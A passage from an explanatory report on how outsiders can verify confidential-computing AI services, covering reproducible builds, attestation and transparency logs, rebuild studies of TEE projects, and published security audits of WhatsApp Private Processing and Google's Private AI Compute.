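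This reply refutes the stronger claim that outsiders can verify nothing, but the verification it describes requires specialist work instead of a mechanical comparison. If the full source were public and the build reproducible, one person could confirm the match and many programmers could then read the source. Without both, specialists have to reconstruct the relevant parts of the program and repeat the work whenever a new release changes them. Before Apple released anything, Trail of Bits warned that reverse engineering might be difficult or even impossible for Apple's custom machine-learning hardware. This kind of search can turn up accidental flaws, as it did with Sentry's, but a backdoor deliberately hidden in a large program without symbols would be much harder to find.

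## What can an independent rebuilder establish, and how often can one succeed?

Suppose the manufacturer, unlike Apple, publishes the complete source code of its purchasing agent and makes the build reproducible, and a university's security group offers to check the result.

### From a tagged release to a measurement

The source code alone isn't enough for a rebuild, because the group also has to repeat the conditions of the original build. The software's authors define those conditions, according to Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about rebuilding the Debian operating system, so the manufacturer has to document them. The group would then proceed roughly like this:

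1. It downloads the source of the release from the public repository. A tag such as "v2.3" marks the version, but the manufacturer could move the tag later, so the group also notes the commit, a hash that identifies the exact source.
2. It sets up the documented environment, with the same operating system, compiler version, settings and directory names.
3. It fetches every library the code depends on and compares each with a hash listed in the source. Fixing dependencies in this way is known as pinning.
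4. It compiles the code and packs it into an image, *B′*.
5. It calculates the measurement *m(B′)* that the hardware would report for this image, using the service's launch settings.
6. It compares the result with the value in the transparency log and with the measurement in an attestation report from the live service.

The group is looking for the equality

$$m(B') = r_{\text{log}} = m_{\text{live}}.$$

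If all three values agree, the live service started from the image that the published source produces. If only the rebuilt value differs, either somebody changed the program between source and binary or the group failed to repeat the build exactly. If only the live value differs, the service is running another release or an unlisted program. The supplier's server can detect this mismatch without a rebuilder. After a match, the group signs a statement of the commit, environment and measurement, and the supplier's server can require this statement before accepting a hash.

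*Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a set of slides from FOSDEM 2024, lists the layers of a confidential virtual machine as its firmware, bootloader, kernel and user programs, with the processor's microcode and firmware underneath. Outsiders can rebuild the upper layers if the source is public, but they have to take the microcode from the chip maker as it is.

### What a match proves

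A match shows that neither the manufacturer nor an intruder on its build server added the price-copying line during compilation. To steal the prices, the manufacturer would have to put the line in the public source and hope that nobody noticed it.

The group's statement does not replace a review because, as Levsen says, insecure software remains insecure even if it builds reproducibly. A match also would not reveal a malicious compiler if the manufacturer and the group had both used it, since both would get the same altered binary.

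A rebuilder also can't check anything that the measurement leaves out, such as a settings file that the purchasing agent downloads after launch. A match covers only one release. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) lists the need for independent parties who keep rebuilding as one of the method's drawbacks.

Remote attestation has some value without reproducible builds, because specialists can study an attested binary directly, as they do with Apple's. But Apple offers large rewards and attracts many researchers. When nobody is studying a manufacturer's binaries, the title of the FOSDEM slides is close to the truth in calling attestation without reproducible builds "worthless".

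### Why an honest build may not match

The hashes themselves don't reveal whether a mismatch is innocent. If the manufacturer has published the binary, the group can compare the two files and see where they differ, but if it has published only the hash, the group has to guess. Wilde and colleagues describe most of the usual causes:

| Cause | How it changes the image | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The compiler or packaging tool writes the current time into a file | Use a fixed date |
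| Build paths | The program contains the name of the directory where somebody compiled it | Fix the directory, or have the compiler replace its name |
| File order | Two computers list the same files in a different order, and the build tool follows it | Sort the files first |
| Unpinned dependencies | An instruction to install a library fetches a newer version | Pin each version and hash |
| Embedded keys or certificates | The image contains a secret, or a certificate that the build script creates afresh each time | Add them after launch |

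Levsen lists timestamps and build paths as common causes, ahead of "all the rest", and says there might be backdoors somewhere in there.

Most of these differences are accidental, but embedding keys can be a deliberate choice. Nginx-SGX and MongoDB-SGX are versions of the Nginx web server and the MongoDB database for Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that isolates a single process. Their build scripts generate a new certificate every time, and the certificate is part of the measured code, so even the original developers would get a different measurement if they built the same source twice. The developers confirmed this to Wilde and colleagues, who attribute the design to ease of deployment. The purchasing agent avoids this problem because it generates its keys inside the TEE after launch.

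Some builds can be reproduced only for a while. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) describes a case involving grep, a common search tool. A rebuilding server for Arch Linux had recorded the package as reproducible, but a user's own server couldn't reproduce it. The build downloads translations from a remote site, so its result depends on when it runs. The user suggested that rebuilders periodically repeat even their successful rebuilds.

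Old releases also become harder to build at all. In a study summarised in the project's July 2026 report (Reproducible Builds, 2026), researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app catalogue F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They could still build 83% of the versions, and 94% of those builds gave identical files, so they reproduced about 78% overall. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the build failures. If the supplier began to suspect a leak two years after sending its prices, it might find that nobody could rebuild the release any more. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by archiving its dependencies, and the university group can reduce it by rebuilding each release as it appears.

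### Attempts to rebuild 115 TEE projects

Wilde and colleagues studied how often rebuilding works for TEE software in general. They took 95 projects from a public list of open-source SGX software and 21 from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. One project was in both sets, which left 115. Each had seen some development since January 2020.

An outsider couldn't attempt the comparison for 88 of the 115. The developers of 59 had published source code but no measurement or finished binary to compare it with, those of 7 had published a measurement or binary but no source code, and those of 22 had published none of these.

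The researchers compiled 25 of the other 27, and the remaining two needed libraries that were no longer available. Seven projects matched with the help of public documentation alone, including the service that tells users of the messaging app Signal which of their contacts also use it. The researchers then wrote to the developers of the other 20. Nine teams replied, and three of the replies led to a match. In total, the researchers reproduced ten projects, about 9% of the 115 and 37% of the 27 where they had something to compare.

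Three of the cases show how much can depend on details that only the developers know:

- **CCF** is Microsoft's framework for running shared applications in TEEs. The researchers compiled its SGX version without trouble but got the wrong measurement. The missing detail was the name of the directory on Microsoft's build server, and once the developers supplied it, the measurement matched.
- **Gramine** runs ordinary Linux programs inside SGX. The documentation named Ubuntu 22.04 as the platform, but the official release came from Debian 11, with particular libraries, compiler settings and environment variables. The researchers got a match after the developers had given them all of these.
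- **Secret Network** is a blockchain that keeps the contents of its contracts private. Its SGX program includes a signature made with an undisclosed key, so no outsider can reproduce it, although the source is public. Users have to trust the developers that the program comes from that source.

Secret Network's newer version for AMD's SEV-SNP matched without help. Its version for Intel's TDX matched only in part. The launch measurement and one of the four registers that software can extend at runtime agreed with the release, but the other three registers did not. The developers didn't answer the researchers' questions about it. A client that compared only the launch measurement would have counted the TDX version as a success.

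In other cases nobody found the cause of the mismatch. The researchers spent extra effort on MobileCoin, a payment network, and Mystikos, another system for running Linux programs in SGX. They ruled out timestamps, build paths, file systems and compiler randomness for MobileCoin, but their build still didn't match. For Mystikos they rebuilt with the original build path, recovered from the published binary, but the measurement was still wrong. It also changed with the type of file system on the disk. Neither development team replied, so tampering remains possible in both cases, though there is no evidence of it.

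### Build tools and motives

None of the 31 academic projects was reproducible. Among the other 84, the success rate varied with the main build system:

| Main build system | Projects | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nix, Bazel or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| None specified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

Nix, Bazel and Yocto push developers to pin what goes into a build. Docker packages a program with its environment, but a Dockerfile, the file of instructions for building that package, may include a command to install a library without pinning it. One developer complained to the researchers that such a command can fetch "anything".

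A difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 80 times (p = 0.012), but it doesn't show that the manufacturer could raise its chances from 5% to 43% by switching to Nix. The 84 projects include those without public source or a reference value, so the rates partly measure whether developers published these. Teams that care about reproducibility are also more likely to choose Nix. The top group has only seven projects, so one more failure would have cut its rate to 29%.

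The researchers also interviewed 12 maintainers of SGX projects, half of them in academic positions. Only one treated reproducibility as a priority and held back releases that failed the test. Eight said it had little or no priority. Seven took "reproducible" to mean that others could replicate published results or a program's output, and only three described getting the same binary from the same source. Six complained of limited control over the build environment, which another team or an outside supplier may manage.

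The companies that had made the effort found it moderate. One maintainer's team had assigned an employee to the task for five or six weeks, and another maintainer estimated that it took 5% to 10% of development work over the years. But the second maintainer, who advertises reproducibility, found that customers lose interest when they learn what checking involves and are content with a ticked box. Another said that companies "know this is a problem, but they don't care about this". Twelve volunteers can't represent the whole field, and they may care about reproducibility more than most. Still, their accounts fit the test results, in which the most common failure was that nobody had published the necessary files. Wilde and colleagues suggest that customers write reproducibility into their contracts. The supplier could also require it, by refusing to send prices until an outsider has reproduced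 the agent's image.

### How far the results apply to AI services

The sample included all kinds of TEE software, and 95 of the 115 projects used SGX. An AI service usually runs in a confidential virtual machine, which adds an operating system, graphics drivers and many libraries, so there is more to rebuild and more that can differ. One interviewee thought reproducibility was practically impossible for systems of that size.

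The few virtual-machine projects in the study did better. Five had both source code and a reference value, four for SEV-SNP and one for TDX, and the four SEV-SNP projects matched without help from their developers. Only six of 22 SGX projects matched, three of them with help. CCF and Secret Network became easier to reproduce when their developers moved to the newer hardware. Wilde and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the technologies and concluded that the problem doesn't depend on the type of TEE. But their comparison included only 17 non-academic projects for SEV-SNP and TDX, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

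The four successes are CCF, Secret Network's virtual machine, a server that manages encryption keys, and a toolkit for running Go programs without an operating system. None is an inference server. They show that a whole virtual machine can be reproducible, but neither ten in 115 nor four in five is an estimate of the success rate for AI services.

### Tinfoil

Tinfoil runs AI models in TEEs and publishes the code that handles its customers' requests. Its blog post *Publish, Audit, Attest* (January 2025, updated that September) describes reproducible builds as still a goal. GitHub, which hosts the source, also compiled it on its own machines and signed a public log entry giving the repository, the commit, the tools and the resulting measurements.

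Building the code on GitHub's machines gives better evidence than a hash from the operator's own computer. A Tinfoil engineer who wanted to leak prompts would have to change the public source code or build script, or break into GitHub's machines. But customers still have to trust GitHub to compile the code honestly, which Tinfoil listed among its remaining trust assumptions.

Tinfoil now describes its virtual machine image as byte-for-byte reproducible. According to its current documentation, the log proves which binary GitHub built but doesn't by itself prove that the binary matches the published source. An auditor can check this by rebuilding the image and comparing its measurement with the log. Tinfoil considers rebuilding too slow for every connection but fine for an occasional audit.

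Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* says that the processor measures the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system and the command that starts the kernel. That command contains the hash of a configuration file, which lists the image version, the containers to run and a hash that commits the service to particular model weights. The kernel checks each block of the weights against this commitment as it reads it from the disk. A rebuilder would therefore have to reproduce the image, take the configuration file from the public repository, and calculate the measurement from both.

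The promise of reproducibility applies to the image, which doesn't contain the program that answers requests. Tinfoil uses vLLM, an open-source inference server, which runs in one of the containers named in the configuration file. A rebuilder who reproduced the image would know which container the service loads, but someone would also have to rebuild the container to learn whether it came from vLLM's published source.

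No outsider appears to have published a rebuild of Tinfoil's image as of early December 2026, though a customer may have done one privately. Phala, another confidential computing company, has a tool that automatically compares Tinfoil's attestation with a published manifest, according to its guide, *Tinfoil Verification*. This tests whether the service is running what the manifest lists, without anyone having to compile anything. The security firm zkSecurity included build reproducibility in an audit of Phala's own platform, dstack. Until someone publishes a similar check of Tinfoil's builds, "byte-for-byte reproducible" is the operator's own claim, though an outsider could disprove it with a single careful rebuild.

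A successful rebuild would protect customers only if their software used the result. By default, Tinfoil's client software trusts releases from a given repository, including new ones that no outsider has rebuilt. A trial feature lets customers pin a release by its hash, so they could accept only a release that a rebuilder had confirmed. But requests first go to a router in its own TEE, which forwards them to the server for the chosen model. The router accepts the latest release from that model's repository. Even if a customer pinned a router release that a rebuilder had confirmed, a model server that nobody had rebuilt could still process the customer's prompts. The router publishes the release it has verified for each model, so the customer could compare that list with the rebuilder's results.

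### Rebuilding the parts

A rebuilder can reproduce an image without compiling most of the software in it. Red Hat (2026) rebuilds the container images of its Hummingbird project after every change, on a separate system from the one that made them. It says these rebuilds only reassemble the images from finished packages and don't recompile the packages. If a package contained a backdoor, both images would contain it and their hashes would still match.

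To extend the check to the packages, somebody has to rebuild them too. Flashbots' *Building Trust Through Reproducibility* describes TEE images that come with a manifest of every Debian package inside. Debian's volunteers rebuild packages continuously, so a client can look up whether anyone has reproduced each package in the manifest.

When one of Debian's official machines compiles a package, it writes a file listing the versions of the tools and libraries it used. Since 2024, a server at reproduce.debian.net has used these files to repeat the builds. It fetches the listed versions, sets up a minimal system, compiles the package in isolation and compares the result with the package on Debian's download server. In May 2026, Levsen counted five or six such servers for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He asked for more so that users wouldn't have to put all their trust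 in him.

Debian also has an older test system, which builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, calls this a stress test and says users care more about whether others can reproduce the binaries they install. Reproducing those binaries also matters for security, because if a compromised build machine shipped an altered package, two test builds elsewhere could still match each other, and only a comparison with the shipped file can expose the attack.

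The success rates are far higher than for TEE software. Sibaud (2026), in *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture*, gives the figures for packages in Debian's next release that work on any type of processor: 23,371 reproduced and 414 not. Levsen's results from 9 May 2026 for packages compiled for ordinary PC and server processors were as follows:

| Part of Debian | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
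|---|---|---|
| Next release (forky) | 97.2% | 512 |
| Current release (trixie) | 95.6% | 803 |
| Security updates for the current release | 82.7% | 15 |

The rate for security updates is based on a small number of packages, but these are the ones operators have to install quickly. Even a high rate leaves some packages in a large system that can't be reproduced. Levsen describes a computer with 2,268 packages, 60 of which were not reproducible. An image made from the same packages would include 60 whose origin no rebuilder had confirmed.

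That month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the next release if they can't be reproduced. It also keeps out existing packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and existing packages that were never reproducible may stay for now.

These results don't apply to Tinfoil's image, which is based on Ubuntu. Ubuntu takes much of its source from Debian but compiles its own packages, and it isn't among the systems Levsen lists for the rebuilding software.

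### Python packages and OSS Rebuild

Inference servers also depend on Python packages, which developers usually download from the PyPI index. Cannon (2026) says in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that these packages have no defined way to support reproducible builds. He wrote it while running for election to the Python Packaging Council. He thinks a system for reproducible builds could work without any effort from the people who upload packages. As a side benefit, he expects a record of each package's build tools to show which packages were built with a tool later found to be compromised.

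Google already rebuilds some of these packages without their authors' involvement. Its OSS Rebuild project covers popular Python, JavaScript and Rust packages, and had results for thousands of them at its launch in July 2025, according to Slashdot's *Google Launches OSS Rebuild*. The software works out likely build instructions, compiles the package and compares the result with the published file, which can reveal code that isn't in the public source. Anyone can use a Google command to fetch the instructions and repeat a rebuild.

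The comparison is looser than Debian's. As Willison explains in *Introducing OSS Rebuild*, the software first removes differences that don't affect the contents, such as how a tool compressed the files. A hardware measurement must match exactly, but the two checks can still work together. The university group would put the published package, pinned by its hash, into the purchasing agent's image and so get exactly the same bytes as the manufacturer. The group would rely on Google for evidence that the package came from its source.

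### How suspicious is a mismatch?

The likelihood that a mismatch means tampering depends on how often honest builds fail to match. Let *p* be the probability of tampering before the rebuild and *u* the share of honest builds that don't match. If a tampered build never matches, then

$$P(\text{tampering} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,u}.$$

Suppose the supplier thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody altered the purchasing agent during the build. In the tests by Wilde and colleagues, 18 of the 25 projects that compiled didn't match at the first attempt. If all 18 were honest, *u* is 0.72, and a mismatch raises the supplier's estimate only from 1% to 1.4%. With the failure rate Sibaud reports for Debian packages, *u* is about 0.017, and the estimate rises to 37%.

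The manufacturer's own record is a better guide than either figure. If ten releases in a row have matched and the eleventh doesn't, the supplier has good reason to worry. But a mismatch in the first release anyone has tried to rebuild probably comes from a timestamp or a missing detail in the instructions. In either case, the supplier can withhold its prices until a rebuilder gets a match, as Debian now holds back new packages, and leave the manufacturer to find the cause.

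## What does a third-party audit add, and what does it miss?

The university group that rebuilt the purchasing agent's image can confirm which source code the image came from. A rebuild doesn't show whether the manufacturer's staff can change the agent's settings after launch, whether one engineer acting alone can publish a hash, or whether the diagnostic log leaks prices. An auditor can investigate all three, because the operator commissioning the audit can give the auditor access to its unpublished code, design documents and machines.

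### Two audits of WhatsApp Private Processing

Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing, a WhatsApp service that summarises a user's unread messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta's servers can't read them, but a language model needs the unencrypted text to summarise them. Meta therefore runs the model in TEEs on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the path of a request. A relay at Fastly hides the phone's network address and passes the encrypted request to Meta. There, a TEE called the orchestrator decrypts it and sends the messages to a second TEE, where a model writes the summary. A model in a third TEE checks the summary against Meta's standards. The phone verifies the orchestrator, and the orchestrator verifies the other two TEEs. The phone accepts the orchestrator's measurement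 only if Cloudflare has signed it. Meta's engineers submit the measurements for signing, so *R* contains whatever Meta has submitted and Cloudflare has signed.

Hess and colleagues work for Trail of Bits, which put six consultants on the review from 3 to 28 February 2025, before the service launched. They spent two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had full access to the source code, documentation and deployed machines, and they ran the service's images under modified hypervisors to test them against a hostile host. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review that took 115 person-days in the first half of 2025, nearly twice Trail of Bits' 12 engineer-weeks.

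Neither firm found any sign that Meta could read messages during processing or kept them afterwards. A phone can't detect either problem from outside, and rebuilding the image wouldn't rule them out.

They did find many flaws. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a web page about the review, counts 28 findings, eight of them of high severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 and partly fixed four, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. The full report breaks the figures down by severity:

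| Outcome | High | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| All findings | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

NCC Group's full report (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Security and Privacy Assessment*) lists 21 findings, of which three are medium severity, 14 low and four informational. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four, and had not yet fixed one when the review ended.

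### Flaws that a rebuild would not reveal

Outsiders could have rebuilt every image perfectly and still missed seven of Trail of Bits' eight high-severity findings. Four of those seven involved checks that the phone didn't make properly.

For instance, the attestation reports contained no nonce, so someone who broke into a TEE once could have saved its report and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. The phone also accepted the firmware version number in the report without checking it against AMD's certificate, so an attacker with old, compromised firmware could have passed it off as new. Meta fixed both problems. The supplier in the example faces the same danger if it uses the manufacturer's client software, because rebuilding the server image doesn't protect a client that skips some of the checks.

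The other three concerned things that reached the TEE from outside. One was a settings file that the host machine supplied after the processor had taken the measurement. Meta hadn't restricted the file's contents enough. Trail of Bits explains that an insider could have used it to make the TEE load a malicious program, such as one that logs every message. The attestation would still have succeeded, and a rebuilt image would still have matched.

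Meta could have fixed this by measuring the file, but the settings in it describe internal infrastructure that may change quickly, so Meta restricted the settings instead. Bakos Lang and colleagues report that the TEE now accepts only settings from a fixed list, with short values that contain only harmless characters.

The host also supplied the tables an operating system uses to identify its hardware. The measurement didn't cover these either, so a malicious host could have used them to describe fake devices with access to the TEE's memory. Meta now includes the tables' expected digest in the measurement. The third finding was that the TEEs switched on the GPUs' confidential mode but didn't verify that the GPUs were genuine Nvidia hardware. An insider could have placed a device between the TEE and the GPU to record the data. The TEEs now check the GPUs' attestation before the service starts.

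NCC Group also examined a part of the system that resembles the purchasing agent's diagnostic log. Messages from Meta's programs pass through a filter before they leave the TEE, and the filter is supposed to block everything a developer hasn't marked as safe. According to Meta's documentation, it also blocked any line with characters outside the basic English set, since these might come from user data, but the code didn't do this. A rebuilder would have reproduced the faulty filter exactly. Bakos Lang and colleagues found the fault by comparing the code with the documentation, and Meta corrected it.

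### Images that outsiders couldn't rebuild

The remaining high-severity finding, number 18, was that outsiders couldn't rebuild the images. Meta planned to publish the binaries, as Apple does, but the images combined public Linux packages with programs Meta had compiled itself. Hess and colleagues point out that changing a single instruction in one of these programs could be enough to add a backdoor.

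The auditors' main worry was an insider who deceives Meta as well as its users. At the time, engineers compiled the bootloader by hand and kept it in internal storage, from which the build process fetched it. In the report's scenario, a developer replaces it during a legitimate update with a version that checks the rest of the system less strictly. Colleagues expect the update to change the measurement, so they approve the new one for the log. The altered bootloader behaves normally in every test, and the developer later uses the weakened check to start a malicious system under the approved measurement.

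Trail of Bits judged the service by "eventual transparency", under which an image may contain malicious code as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. Hess and colleagues concluded that a single engineer could have hidden code so well that even Meta's security staff would probably never find it. They recommended building everything automatically from recorded source code and requiring two independent teams to approve each log entry. In the long term, they wanted outsiders to be able to reproduce the images.

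Meta replied that it had introduced automatic builds, which verify where each binary came from, and was working towards greater reproducibility. Hess and colleagues reviewed the fixes and confirmed that every binary now came from recorded source code or had its hash on a recorded list. They marked the finding as partly fixed because the images weren't fully reproducible, and Trail of Bits says in its later blog post that full reproducibility remains difficult. The new controls make it harder for one engineer to deceive Meta, but an outsider who distrusts Meta as a whole still has to rely on Meta's build system.

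### Gaps in the transparency log

When NCC Group began its review, the phone checked the signed log entry if the server sent one, but also accepted servers that sent none. Anyone able to run a server in Meta's system could therefore have used an unlogged image by leaving the entry out. A code comment had already marked this exception for removal, and Meta took it out during the review.

Trail of Bits reported five other problems with the log:

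- **Test logs (finding 20).** Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, and the phone didn't check which one an entry came from. An engineer could have registered a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored. Meta fixed this.
- **Old entries (21).** Entries never expired, so an insider could have gone back to an old image with a known flaw. Entries for machine images now expire after three weeks.
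- **Ignored errors (23).** Model weights and prompts have log entries too, which the TEE checks as it starts. When the auditors altered one of these files, the check failed as it should, but the service started anyway. It now refuses to start.
- **Missing file names (19).** The digest of a folder of weights or prompts doesn't cover the names of the files. Meta hasn't fixed this.
- **Unconnected entries (27).** Nothing in the log ties new entries to old ones. Meta hasn't fixed this either.

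For the file names, consider a folder with two files, whose contents in alphabetical order of their names are $c_1$ and $c_2$. Its digest is

$$d = H(H(c_1) \,\|\, H(c_2)).$$

The digest formula doesn't include file names. An engineer could give reviewers a folder with a harmless prompt and an odd file that the service never reads, then rename the files, keeping their order, so that the service reads the odd one. The digest would stay the same. Meta replied that these files can't run code and that its access controls make the attack less feasible. The report's opening summary lists this finding as resolved, but the table of findings and the detailed review of the fixes both list it as unresolved. A client that relies on an audit should therefore read the detailed findings as well as the summary.

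Finding 27 concerns the log's structure. Cloudflare signs the list of current digests at regular intervals, called epochs, but each signature stands alone. If Meta and Cloudflare colluded, they could replace an old epoch, and a researcher who arrived later would have to compare every epoch with somebody else's copy to notice. Hess and colleagues suggest including the log's previous digest in each new one:

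$$D_{t+1} = H(D_t \,\|\, T_{t+1})$$

Here $T_{t+1}$ is the new entry. Two people who agree on the latest digest would then agree on the whole history. For the long term, Bakos Lang and colleagues recommend a Merkle tree. They add that Meta calls the signed entries "inclusion proofs" in its documents, a term that normally implies such a tree. Meta answered that an attack would need two separate companies to cooperate, and that future versions would allow cryptographic verification.

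### How far the two audits agreed

Judging by their titles and descriptions, seven flaws appear in both reports. The firms often disagreed about how serious they were:

| Flaw | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file outside the measurement | High | Low |
| Firmware version not checked against the certificate | High | Low |
| Phone accepts any AMD chip, not only Meta's | High | Low |
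| Phone doesn't check which log an entry comes from | High | Low |
| Meta could give each user a different encryption key | Medium | Medium |
| Length of the encrypted answer reveals information | Low | Informational |
| Old log entries never expire | Informational | Medium |

The ratings differ partly because the firms use different scales. NCC Group combines the possible damage and the difficulty of an attack into one rating, while Trail of Bits reports difficulty separately. But this doesn't explain the last row, where NCC Group gave the higher rating. It also doesn't fully explain the first row, because the firms described different consequences. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group noted that someone could change network addresses in the settings file without detection. Trail of Bits realised that someone could use the same file to make the TEE run a malicious program.

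The right rating for the AMD row depends on who the attacker is. Researchers have extracted signing keys from some AMD processors, and such keys are available online. An attacker with one of these keys could forge an attestation report that the phone would accept. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered this hard to exploit, partly because the attacker would also have to compromise some of Meta's own infrastructure. That requirement is little protection against Meta's engineers, who are the attackers in Trail of Bits' scenario. The supplier in the example mainly fears the manufacturer's own staff, so the higher rating fits its case better.

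Together the firms reported 42 different flaws (28 + 21 − 7). Trail of Bits' report alone lacks a third of them, and NCC Group's lacks half. Ecologists use overlaps of this kind to estimate how many fish a lake contains. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same formula here gives

$$\hat{N} = \frac{28 \times 21}{7} = 84,$$

which would mean that both firms missed another 42 flaws. This is no more than a rough illustration. The firms had different scopes and saw different versions of the code, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Some flaws are also easier to find than others, which has the opposite effect. Still, with so little overlap, it would be surprising if the two firms had found everything.

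### Google's Private AI Compute

When Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025, outsiders had little evidence about it besides a published ledger of digests and one commissioned review, by Anderson and colleagues at NCC Group. Ten consultants worked on the review between April and September, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). They spent 21 of their 100 person-days on the architecture, 20 on cryptography, 44 on selected components and 15 on the public summary.

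The consultants examined things that nobody could learn from a digest or, in some cases, even from a binary. They read the rules that decide what each administrator can do on the servers, looked at what happens to data in memory when a program crashes, and went through more than 370 internal services that the main programs may contact.

The consultants relied on Google for several of these checks. They didn't have permission to run the crash test themselves, so Google shared a screen, crashed the three main programs and showed that no copy of their memory was saved. According to Google's documents, only these three programs process raw user data, but the consultants couldn't feasibly check whether any other program does. They thought the access rules looked appropriate, but didn't examine how Google enforces them. Their review of the 370 services was "light-touch", and some of the links Google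 supplied led to no documentation. Besides the AMD-based platform, the scope left out the phone apps that use the service.

The crash test did turn up a possible leak, because developers could read a crashed program's error messages, which might contain user data. Google replied that its systems remove everything except fixed text from messages written while a program handles user data. It acknowledged that this process could have bugs and said it had automated tests to catch them.

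Anderson and colleagues list 11 findings, three of them medium, four low and four informational. One of the medium findings is that Google might be able to identify users by matching login times to request times. Google answered that the large number of users makes this difficult. Every finding is marked "Reported", and the public summary contains no retest. Google said it was working on the findings, but the summary, unlike the WhatsApp reports, doesn't show which flaws remained at launch.

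Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, open more of its code and binaries to inspection, commission further audits, and extend its bug bounty programme to the service. Since then, the Oak team has set up its new log, but the code and binaries were still closed when *OpenPcc* appeared in 2026.

### Who sets the terms of an audit

The audited companies commissioned all three reviews. Trail of Bits' scope excluded collusion between Meta and either Cloudflare or Fastly, as well as advanced physical attacks on the processors. Hess and colleagues rated the unconnected log entries as only informational because an attack would require out-of-scope collusion. For a client that doesn't trust the operator, collusion may be one of the main risks.

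Operators can reply that somebody has to limit an audit's scope, since no team can examine everything in a few weeks, and that only operators can give access to their private systems. Readers can also learn from published reports what the auditors left out. The supplier could negotiate the scope before it shares its prices, for example by insisting that the auditor treat the manufacturer's management as a possible attacker.

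Auditors have a reason to avoid upsetting a customer who pays them and might hire them again. The pool of specialists is also small, and five of the eight consultants named on NCC Group's WhatsApp report also worked on the firm's review for Google. The WhatsApp reports show no sign that either softened the findings. For example, Meta said that publishing a list of its processors' certificates was enough to solve the problem with AMD chips, but Trail of Bits marked the finding as only partly fixed because outsiders can't tell from the list whether anyone has tampered with a processor.

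Publication is a harder problem, because it usually depends on the operator. Trail of Bits' report is public at Meta's request. An operator that dislikes a report may be able to keep it private and hire another firm. Suppose that an audit has an even chance of missing a serious flaw, and that a dishonest manufacturer commissions three independent audits and publishes only the most favourable. The chance that at least one misses the flaw is

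$$1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875.$$

A single clean report is therefore weaker evidence if readers don't know how many audits there were. The operator could address this by announcing each audit before it starts. The WhatsApp reports are less open to the suspicion of selective publication, since Meta published two and neither was clean.

Some material stays secret even when the report is public. Meta shows its model weights and prompts only to reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Bakos Lang and colleagues wrote that they had seen enough to reach "high confidence", but readers have to take this on trust. The team suggested that Meta deposit copies of the secret files with a third party, who could later prove exactly what the service had been running if anyone raised concerns. Software can also audit the code inside a TEE without showing it to anyone.

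### Tying an audit to a hash

To use an audit, the supplier's server has to know whether it covers the code that is running now. Let *A* be the set of measurements that an auditor has examined and approved. The server could then require

$$m(B) \in R \cap A,$$

so that it accepts only images that both the manufacturer and the auditor have approved.

None of the three reviews makes this possible. Trail of Bits lists its targets' programming languages and platforms, but no commit or image hash. NCC Group's WhatsApp team says it read the latest code at the start of its review. The fixes carry Meta's internal reference numbers, which outsiders can't look up. Anderson and colleagues name the commit of an open-source library they reviewed, but give no digests for Google's servers, although Google was about to publish such digests in its ledger.

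An audit can be out of date by the time it is published, because code changes quickly. Trail of Bits finished its main review on 28 February 2025 and its last check of the fixes on 23 May, but did not deliver the final report until 26 August. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the code they examined may differ from the code at launch.

Some of the code changed during the audits. NCC Group had criticised the libraries in Meta's inference software for lacking common protections against attack. By the retest in April, Meta had replaced that software with vLLM, which Tinfoil also uses. vLLM handles users' messages, but NCC Group's scope excluded the code's open-source dependencies. The reports also give different limits on how long log entries remain valid. NCC Group found a 90-day limit for all types in early April, while Trail of Bits later found a three-week limit for machine images. Meta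 may have changed the limit in between.

An auditor could sign a statement that names the commit it read, the measurement of the resulting image, the scope, the date and any remaining flaws. The measurement is the difficult part because auditors mostly read source code, while the processor measures a binary. If the build is reproducible, the auditor can compile the commit itself and calculate the measurement. Otherwise it has to examine the binary directly or trust the operator's record of the build. For this reason, Hess and colleagues recommend that every published image correspond to a single commit containing all the relevant source, even if only contracted auditors can see that source.

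A statement of this kind would expire with the next release, and a full audit of every release would be slow and expensive. A cheaper option is for an outside reviewer to examine only the changes and publish the result. Trail of Bits recommends this when Meta can't publish an image promptly, for example because the image fixes a flaw that is still secret. A small change can still interact badly with old code, so somebody would have to repeat the full audit from time to time. The supplier and manufacturer would also have to agree on what happens when a fix can't wait for any review.

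Meta was also considering a design that would keep the applications separate from the operating system image, so that a change to one wouldn't require a new review of the other. Hess and colleagues warned that this design would weaken attestation, because a malicious application that broke out of its container could produce attestation reports with false measurements for the applications.

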